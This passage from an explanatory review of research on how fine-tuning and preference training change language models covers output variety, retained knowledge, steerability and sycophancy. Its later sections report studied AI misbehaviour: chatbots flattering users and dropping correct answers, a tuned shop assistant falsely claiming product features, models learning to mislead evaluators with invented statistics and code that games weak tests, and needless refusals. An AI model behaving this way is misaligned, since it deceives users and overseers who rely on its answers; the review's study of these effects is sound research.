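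Tuned models other than Llama and Olmo also produce narrow outputs. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study by Jiang and others that Karouzos and colleagues cite, found little variety in the outputs of tuned models from many families and of many sizes. Comparing finished models can show how common the problem is, but not which training stage caused it.

### When SFT leaves a model too varied

If SFT always narrowed models, its large share of the loss in Olmo 3 would be easy to explain. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, show that it doesn't. They measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

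C(π) = Σ π(y)²

They then divide the model's value by the value for the people or data it is supposed to imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as its target, a higher ratio means it is too narrow, and a lower ratio means too varied. For example, if people split 50–50 on a survey question and a model splits 90–10, the ratio is 0.82 / 0.50, or 1.64. If people split 90–10 and the model splits 50–50, the ratio is 0.61, and the model gives the minority answer far too often.

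With too few examples, SFT can leave a model on either side of 1, depending on where the model started and what it is learning. With more examples, the error must shrink, because

| C(target) − C(model) | ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

With enough data, SFT reduces the quantity under the root. A model that imitates a varied population well must therefore be about as varied as that population.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small instruction-tuned models. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models initially gave less varied answers than people did, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After SFT on enough human answers, all four models had ratios close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models gave more varied solutions than human programmers did. SFT brought both the more varied and the less varied models closer to the human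 level.

This helps explain the Olmo 3 results. Two related teacher models produce a narrow range of outputs, so a student that imitates them well will too. The same explanation applies to text-davinci-002, which was trained on demonstrations and top-rated outputs that are much less varied than the text a base model learns from.

### The part that belongs to preferences

Preference tuning accounts for about 6% of the variety lost between the base model and the end of DPO in Olmo 3's Think line, and 38% in its Instruct line. In the Tülu games, its share was between 38% and 71%. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. They show that the preference stage can cause anything from a small part of the loss to most of it, and that it tends to matter more when SFT has left some variety to lose.

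Those figures are all for DPO. For RLHF with a separate reward model, the most relevant evidence is an experiment by Kirk and others (2024), which Skobelev and colleagues describe. RLHF made summaries less varied, both for the same text and across different texts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. So the lobotomy account is right that preference tuning can make a model's output less varied, but its stronger prediction, that the largest loss comes with RLHF, doesn't hold in general.

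Comparing stages may also understate the influence of preferences, because some of them enter through the SFT data. Raters had chosen part of text-davinci-002's training examples, and the Instruct line's examples came partly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. A model trained to imitate their answers will also lack any variety those models lost in tuning, and that loss then looks like an effect of SFT. To measure this, researchers would have to run SFT on a wide range of unselected human answers before adding preference tuning. The survey experiments suggest that such a model would keep much more of its variety up to the preference stage.

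## Whether knowledge and skills are lost or only harder to reach

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then gave "completely obliterating it" as one of the likelier outcomes. The model evidently had the answer but hedged. The researchers suspect it learned to hedge partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

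A hedge like this doesn't show that tuning removed an ability, which is what the strong form of the lobotomy account claims. A model may perform a task by default, only when the prompt asks for it or gives examples, only after some retraining, or not even after retraining. If tuning changed only the default, users can still get the old behavior by asking for it. If the model needs retraining, most users can't reach the ability, but developers can still restore it.

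### Exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the model after RLHF. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The prompts included worked examples with explanations, which demonstrated the task for the base model.

The scores on individual exams moved much more than the average. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15.

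| Exam | Questions | Base | After RLHF | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% | +4 |
| Advanced Sommelier (theory) | 385 | 74.8% | 77.1% | +9 |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
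| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |

Most of the large swings come from short exams. The 13-point fall in microeconomics is a difference of four questions, which could easily be chance. The medical exam is by far the longest, so its three-point fall is harder to dismiss as chance, though it is small. If every question counts equally, instead of every exam, the average gain of 0.3 points becomes a loss of about 0.2.

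This is strong evidence against a large, general loss of knowledge in GPT-4. It is weaker evidence about particular facts, because a model could forget some answers and learn others without changing its average score. Multiple choice also tests whether a model can pick out the right answer, which is easier than producing it. OpenAI didn't make this comparison for written answers because its way of collecting them probably favoured the model that follows instructions.

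### The alignment tax

InstructGPT lost some skills. When trained with RLHF but without pretraining data mixed in, it did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The main losses were on SQuAD (answering questions about a passage, some of which have no answer), DROP (counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and French-to-English translation.

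The losses were especially clear when worked examples in the prompt showed the model what to do, so they are hard to attribute to a change in the model's default behavior. SFT may also cause some of the losses. On HellaSwag, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 54.9% before any tuning and 52.8% after SFT alone.

OpenAI tried two ways to recover the lost benchmark performance. The first was to raise β, the coefficient on the KL penalty, to hold the model closer to GPT-3. On the smallest model, the researchers raised it as high as 2.0, a hundred times their usual setting, but scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered and the reward fell sharply. The second, mixing pretraining text into the training, worked better. At a high enough weight, it removed the losses on SQuAD and DROP in the smallest model and lowered the reward only slightly. In the largest model, it reduced the losses on every benchmark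 and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

The difference probably arises because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty is averaged over the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which were mostly customers' instructions, so it does little to control the model's behavior on other kinds of text, which the pretraining mix covers directly. The earlier experiments on learning new facts suggested that the KL penalty may protect a model's knowledge during RLHF, but it may do so only for the kinds of prompt it covers.

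### Predicting what other people would write

A base model's original skill is predicting the next token of any text. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, tested whether tuned models keep it. They compared the base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with tuned versions, including Llama 2 Chat, on nine collections of text that ranged from Wikipedia and new BBC stories to conversations with chatbots. Their measure was perplexity:

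perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models throughout, even on chatbot conversations.

Higher perplexity could just reflect overconfidence, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token scores badly whenever the text continues differently. To check this, Li and colleagues ran a second test that uses only the order of the model's guesses, not their probabilities. Llama 2 had to predict the last word of a story passage, and the score was the number of wrong guesses it ranked above the right one. Tuning raised that number from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

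Temperature scaling, which repaired much of the calibration damage described earlier, can't repair this because it never changes the order of the options. Tuning had changed which words the model expected. In practice, the 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly right answers fell from 68.4% to 56.7%, but the larger model's only from 67.6% to 66.5%.

Next, the researchers retrained both the base and the tuned models on text of the same kind as the tests, and the tuned models still did worse. This is the best evidence here for a loss that goes deeper than default behaviour. But because the base models had the same extra training, the tuned models may have regained the base models' original performance without catching up, and longer training might have closed the gap. Li and colleagues conclude only that the ability is "at least not trivial to recover".

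They suspect that the loss comes with learning to write long answers well, which is easier when the later content is roughly set in advance. They drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that tuned models reused long phrases in the same order, like an outline filled in differently each time. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt. A model that sticks to such an outline can easily predict its own text but will predict people's writing poorly.

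They argue that a model of fixed size can't avoid some trade-off of this kind. OpenAI's experience suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable, since adding the pretraining mix recovered benchmark scores without making raters like the answers less.

Few people ask a chatbot to continue a BBC story, but the result matters to the lobotomy account because it fits the claim in the "clerk" comment that tuned models stop inferring who is writing.

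### Facts and truth inside the model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for facts inside the models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with an SFT-only version and a fully post-trained version.

They began with causal tracing, a method for finding where a model keeps a fact while it reads a sentence. It takes three runs:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each word at each layer.
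2. Do the same with a false statement that differs only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activation at one word and one layer with the one recorded from the true statement.

If the model now leans towards calling the false statement true, the word and layer tested in that run carry information about which city it is and where it lies. The researchers repeated the last run for every word and layer to map where this information is carried. They averaged the maps over many pairs of statements and then compared the models.

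The maps for Llama's base and tuned versions were nearly identical. Across seven sets of statements, the base version's maps correlated with the fully tuned version's at 0.981 to 0.998 and with the SFT version's at 0.979 to 0.998. One set consisted of facts from the fine-tuning data, so the match extended to facts used in tuning.

These correlations are slightly inflated, because the researchers set values in the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing the maps, and places that are zero in both count as agreement. Also, an average map shows where a model retrieves facts of a certain kind, and it could look the same if the model had lost a few of them.

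Du and colleagues tested more directly whether tuning erased anything by copying activations from the base model into the tuned one. This almost always worked, so the tuned model could still use the base model's representations of facts. Copying in the other direction often failed. Tuning had apparently added new ways of representing facts while leaving the old ones usable.

### One direction survives and another changes

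The same study looked for a direction that stands for truth. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Average the points for true statements, average the points for false ones, and subtract:

t = mean(activations for true statements) − mean(activations for false statements)

The result is an arrow from "false" to "true". A probe can then classify a new statement by how far its activation lies along the arrow. Adding the arrow to an activation can also push the model towards answering "true", and subtracting it can push the model towards answering "false".

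The arrows from Llama's base, SFT and fully tuned versions pointed in much the same direction. A probe built on the base model classified the tuned models' activations about as accurately as their own probes did, differing by less than four percentage points on all six test sets. The base model's arrow also flipped the tuned models' answers about as well as their own arrows did.

These results suggest that much of the internal signal the truthfulness account depends on comes from pretraining and survives tuning. However, the results concern whether a statement in the prompt is true. To abstain well, a model needs a slightly different signal of whether it can produce the answer itself.

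Refusal behaved differently, in that the base model's arrow had little in common with those of the tuned models. The researchers built these arrows from 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests, the SFT version 99%, and the fully tuned Llama 98%. Removing the fully tuned model's own refusal arrow cut its rate to 1%. Removing the SFT version's arrow instead cut it to 36%, and removing the base model's arrow left it at 95%. So post-training built most of this mechanism, and much of it was already there after SFT.

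These results come from small models. The largest had 9 billion parameters, and the researchers used it only to study refusal. The facts they tested were also simple, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger. A model sees facts like these many times in pretraining, so they are among the least likely to disappear. The experiments give little reason to expect that a model would also retain an obscure date, and they don't test skills such as writing in an unfamiliar style. They also don't explain why tuned models are overconfident. Du and colleagues checked a group of neurons that adjust a model's confidence without changing its preferred answer and found them largely the same before and after tuning, so the overconfidence must have another cause.

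### Training a model to take one side

The difference between what a model does by default and what it can do matters most for steerability, because firm habits are a problem mainly if the model can't drop them on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) studied this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by deliberately training models to be one-sided.

The study used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. For each of six pairs of values, it trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs for every model and method. It used SFT on Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. GPT-4.1 mini was already a chatbot, so its results measure the effect of further tuning.

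Each model then faced new questions in three versions. One gave no guidance and measured the default. One described a value and told the model to answer according to it, and a question counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction in both directions. The last described a value and asked which answer expressed it, again in both directions. This tests recognition, and it should separate a model that won't take the other side from one that can't tell which side is which. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with SFT:

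| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After retraining on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises which answer is which | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The results were almost the same for work and family questions, two topics that the researchers had kept out of training altogether.

A narrow default doesn't have to bring this loss with it. DPO made GPT-4.1 mini choose the trained side nearly every time at every setting of β. With a strong KL penalty (β at 2), it could still take and recognise either side on more than 80% of questions. With β at 0.05, both figures fell below 25%. (Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the coefficient, so these values are converted.)

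Longer RLHF training also made Llama 3.1 less steerable. With β at 0.001, the model usually chose the trained side by default even when raters disagreed. It did so on 92% of questions when the preferences were unanimous, 93% when a quarter of them favored the other side, and 70% when 45% did.

### Can't, won't or doesn't read the question

When a model failed to take the requested side on a question, it usually also failed to recognise that side. Dierking and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to failed recognition and only a small share to refusal.

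That reading may be too strong. A model guessing at random would pass the recognition test on a quarter of the questions, because it has to be right in both directions. The trained Llama passed on only 11%, which is worse than expected from a model that simply could no longer tell which answer was which. A model that always gave its trained answer, whatever the prompt asked, would pass on none. So part of the failure seems to come from a habit of picking the trained option, which spoils both tests because they offer the same two options as the training did.

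The models' answers in their own words also support this. An AI judge scored these replies from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. Llama scored 6.28 before training. Late in training, when told to take the side it had been trained against, it still argued weakly for that side, scoring 4.89, although by then it took both sides on request in only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions.

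RLHF also looks worse when models answer freely. Averaged over both directions, the score was 5.85 after SFT and between 4.3 and 5.5 after RLHF. These figures are less reliable, because some of the RLHF models produced malformed answers about a third of the time, and the judge's scores exclude those answers.

Training on a single kind of question with a single acceptable side is much cruder than commercial post-training, which combines many aims, but there is similar evidence from ordinary chatbots. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared released models with their base versions on tasks that depend on adapting to the prompt, such as predicting one person's answers from a few earlier ones. The tuned models were usually less accurate. They did better in only seven comparisons, two of which involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer. The tuned models could still use examples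 in the prompt to show general skills, so the problem was specific to taking on somebody else's views or habits.

After preference tuning, a model can keep its knowledge of chemistry and still get worse at playing characters other than its default persona. That decline counts in favour of the lobotomy account, but the exam results don't measure it.

### Is a recoverable loss a loss?

After the one-sided training, Dierking and colleagues retrained Llama only to recognise which answer was which. None of the new examples told the model to take a side, but its ability to do so came back, mostly within a few updates. In most runs, its default hardly moved.

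The retraining may have taught the model something new as well as restoring an ability it already had. Its recognition score ended at 94%, well above the 76% it started with, and the recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts closely enough for practice on one to help with the other. A second experiment, on political survey questions, shows more clearly that retraining did more than restore an earlier ability. The starting model could say which answer matched which group on only 13% of questions, but after one-sided training and then retraining, it could do so on 64%.

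A fairer test would compare how quickly a model relearns old facts with how quickly it learns new ones. If a tuned model fails on facts that its base model knew, researchers could retrain it on those facts and on invented ones of the same kind, such as the made-up towns in the interference experiments. If it needed 100 updates for the old facts and 1,000 for the invented ones, most of what it once knew must have survived in some form. If it needed as many for both, the old facts would be gone for practical purposes, even though the model could answer correctly after retraining. To show that the model had recovered a general skill, researchers would also need it to succeed on examples left out of the retraining, as Llama did.

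Whether the ability counts as lost then depends partly on whether a person can retrain the model. A novelist who uses a chatbot through a website can change the prompt but not the weights. If no reasonable prompt gets a convincing villain out of the model, the ability is lost to the novelist, even if a developer could easily restore it with a few hundred training examples.

Developers may also be able to avoid some losses by adding what they want to keep to the training objective, as OpenAI did with the pretraining mix. Dierking and colleagues propose a similar method for opinions, which penalizes the model for straying from a mix of views the developer has chosen. In two small trials, they used it to reward one side of one value while moving the model's views on another value closer to the chosen mix. The method addresses the views a model expresses by default, and they leave open whether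 it would also keep the model able to take the other side when a user asks.

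## Deference: when pleasing the user makes a model less truthful

People who call chatbots docile usually have several behaviours in mind, and only some of them make a model less truthful.

OpenAI designed InstructGPT to follow instructions, and few users would call that a fault. Following instructions is different from having a uniformly polite manner, because a model can be courteous in every reply and still not do what the user asked. A novelist may find such a manner stifling, while a bank probably wants it for its help desk. Dierking and colleagues consider a default acceptable if context can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, but should switch when it learns that the user is vegan.

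Nearly everyone who studies sycophancy considers it a fault, but users often like it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as endorsing something the user says when the situation calls for a correction or a caveat. Telling a user that a correct proof is correct isn't sycophantic, and disputing the proof to seem independent is the opposite mistake.

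Needless refusal means declining a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The earlier rule for when to guess applies here too. If helping with a harmful request does nine times as much harm as helping with a harmless one does good, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 10%, even though nine in ten requests at that threshold are harmless. A developer may accept this to avoid helping with the tenth, but the other nine users will see a fault. Needless refusal doesn't have to come from preference tuning, since Du and colleagues found much of the refusal mechanism already in place after SFT.

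### How often flattery beat the truth

In 2022, Ethan Perez and others tested whether models agree with users who describe themselves and state an opinion. Large base models already did, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). The blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's base models in 2023 and found little or no sycophancy. Only the later tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

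*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five chatbots on questions of fact. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the least affected.

To find out whether human preferences were responsible, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply a rater chose, but no single feature changed the probability of that choice by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal.

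The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score replies to a user who believed each one. The reward model scored a flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's error usually scored above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering reply scored higher 45% of the time. The flattery was unusually persuasive because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers.

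Optimizing for these scores had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to what the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes and agreed with fewer wrong answers.

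### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how the effect can go either way. If a user states something false, the model's possible replies can be divided into those that agree and those that correct the user.

1. Raters compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one and choose the agreeing reply with probability q. The log-odds, log( q / (1 − q) ), measure their bias on that pair. Call the average over all such pairs B.
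2. Since a Bradley–Terry reward model turns these log-odds into score differences, agreeing replies get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive, provided the reward model fits the raters' choices well.
3. Reinforcement learning then changes the odds that the model agrees:

odds after = odds before × E[ exp(r/β) | agree ] / E[ exp(r/β) | correct ]

The averages are over the reference model's replies. If the reference model agrees 20% of the time and raters prefer every agreeing reply to a correction by 55 to 45, the reward gap is 0.2. With β at 0.1, the tuned model then agrees about 65% of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction by 55 to 45, the tuned model agrees about 3% of the time. If the reference model never agrees with the false claim, the tuned model won't either.

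Strong preferences count for more than weak ones. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% of the time in the tenth, B is about −0.11, so the average reward favours correction. When β is very low, however, the model mostly gives the highest-scoring replies, so a few exceptionally persuasive falsehoods can make it agree more often even if the average agreeing reply scores lower.

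To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a user's mistake, had a model write 64 replies agreeing with each mistake and 64 correcting it, and scored the replies with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of replies to choose from grew, picking the best-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. This could explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the overall effect depends on which kind of prompt is more common and how large the reward gaps are.

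### What base models already do

A model may change its answer less often because it started out more confident, even if the user's suggestion influences it just as much. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, the log of the ratio of its own answer's probability to the suggested answer's. The suggestion reduces this lead by an amount they call the push, and the model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose the push is 3 for both a base model and a tuned one. If the base model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, its lead is about 2.1, so it can switch. If the tuned model gives them 98% and 0.5%, its lead is about 5.3, so it keeps its answer.

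They applied this method to 13 checkpoints from five families of open models and found that deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving way in conversation had different origins. All the base models already gave weight to a claim placed before the question, and gave more to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger described as usually wrong. Giving way in conversation mostly came with post-training. When a user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released models dropped more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

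Preference tuning doesn't always make models more deferential. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model deferred to users most often and DPO reduced the problem, while in OLMo 2 deference increased at every stage.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training with three existing tests. These are the averages for the three models, where higher means more sycophantic:

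| Test | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or indulges the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late rise, nearly 12 points on opinions, came in Olmo 3 from RLVR, which involved no human raters. The advice test also measures how often a model avoids giving direct guidance, the closest of these measures to needless hedging. This rate rose sharply at SFT in all three model families.

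The high base score in the first row seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but the tests apply different kinds of pressure. Yang and colleagues' simulated users went on to give justifications and citations, so a base model that gives weight to claims in its prompt could easily change its answer.

These results weaken the idea that sycophancy begins with preference tuning, but they don't rule out human preferences as a cause. As with variety, models may learn some of the sycophancy by imitation, because chatbots already tuned on preferences wrote much of the SFT data. In all three model families, the preferred replies in the preference data also activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

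### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier, shorter OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

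Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

This is good evidence that user approval can hide deference, because the same kind of feedback helped train the model and justify its release. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

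The thumbs-up button also fits a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues make but haven't tested. They expect a stronger bias towards agreement when the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply, because someone with a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it.

### Satisfied customers and false claims

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech made without regard for its truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for four forms of it in two small Llama models before and after RLHF. Their main test was a simulated shop in which the assistant had information about the products and the customer could see only the prices. They also used a set of political questions and BullshitEval, which contains 2,400 scenarios in which a chatbot gives advice or sells something.

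| Form | What it means | Rise in shop | Rise in BullshitEval | Rise in political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive wording with no substance | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead, such as a fund's past returns without its risks | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
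| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

In the shop, the share of replies that earned the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. One customer wanted an OLED television. Before RLHF, the assistant said its information didn't specify the screen type for two of the televisions. Afterwards, it said those two "could potentially deliver" deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

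RLHF also made the assistant less likely to admit ignorance. When Llama 3 8B had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it said so 62% of the time before RLHF and 10% afterwards. The share of these cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 21% to 85%. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 12% to 68%. Liang and colleagues also found that, after RLHF, the model's statements were much less closely connected to the probability it assigned to their being true. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. This suggests that RLHF hides the model's knowledge more than it damages it.

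The shop is close to a worst case, because the customer couldn't check the claims before giving a rating. The increases were much smaller in the other two tests. An AI judge labelled the replies. It matched the majority of human raters 70–90% of the time, but the raters often disagreed among themselves about what counted as bullshit.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters who are trying to find the truth can also reward falsehoods. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge whether a model's answers were correct, with bonuses for accurate judgements. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage and ten to judge a program. For the passage questions, the researchers trained one model with a reward based on people's judgements of similar answers, and another with a reward based on votes from Chatbot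 Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers rejected, before | Wrong answers rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the earlier rater example, this corresponds to training lowering d, the chance that a rater notices a false answer. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

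After tuning, the model's errors were harder to spot. Both versions made up evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its incorrect programs were also harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote.

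In the programming experiment, the reward came from the two simplest tests for each task, not from human approval. Wen and colleagues chose these tests to imitate how people check programs. Weak automatic checks can therefore cause the same problem. They also trained models on true correctness, using the full set of tests for programs. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

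### Where the two accounts meet

The truthfulness account and the lobotomy account can both be right, because the same approval signal reduces the errors that raters notice and can reward the ones they miss. Suppose raters add s points when a reply agrees with the user and deduct one point if they notice an error, which they do with probability d. A reply that agrees with a false belief then scores higher on average than one that corrects it when s is greater than d. People who hold a false belief are among the least likely to notice that a reply confirming it is wrong, so when users rate their own conversations, d is likely to be lowest where they most welcome agreement.

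A model can score well on truthfulness and still be sycophantic. GPT-4 improved greatly on TruthfulQA, whose questions don't say what the user believes, yet Sharma and colleagues found that it became less accurate when a user suggested a wrong answer. Lowering β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, would push the model harder towards truth on some questions and towards agreement with the user on others, so a developer can't fix the problem just by doing more or less preference tuning.

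### Can better feedback remove the effect?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that these are faults in the feedback, not in learning from preferences. Wen and colleagues' results from models trained on whether answers were actually correct support this, but developers use human ratings largely because they don't have known correct answers for most questions.

Developers could choose raters differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. Raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values from raters in five countries. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while Community Alignment's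 raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, and the researchers didn't train a model on each to test whether it became sycophantic. Even from good data, a model might learn that agreement earns reward if most of the users' claims are valid.

Another option is to have an AI judge apply written principles. Sharma and colleagues did something similar by adding a request for truthful answers before every conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored. Replies chosen this way were less sycophantic. But the choice of principles matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy and social harmony, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with scoring rules that emphasised or played down each one. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points.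 Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Written principles also make no difference unless they affect training or testing. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

A third approach is to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty whenever the model agrees with a false claim:

penalty = β log( E[ exp(r/β) | agree ] / E[ exp(r/β) | correct ] )

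If this is negative, they apply no penalty. In the example where raters preferred agreement by 55 to 45, the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the reward gap. They prove that this correction stops sycophancy from rising while changing the tuned model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. Papadatos and Freedman reported in 2024 that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when they used a reward model to choose among several replies.

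The penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be subtle, and someone has to know that the user's claim is false. It also only returns the model to the reference model's rate of agreement, so the tuned model in the example would still agree with the false claim 20% of the time. If Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is already present after SFT, developers would also have to change the demonstrations.

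At least one commercial training recipe has avoided part of the problem. Yao and colleagues tested how models responded when a user suggested a wrong answer in conversation. Qwen2.5 Instruct usually gave up answers it held loosely, but it gave up only about a quarter of those it held most firmly, fewer than its base model did. Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues couldn't tell which part of Qwen's training made the difference.

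Better training may still not be enough to prevent sycophancy, which also depends on what a chatbot is told about its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without any further training. Developers therefore also need to test models with the memories and profiles they will have in use.
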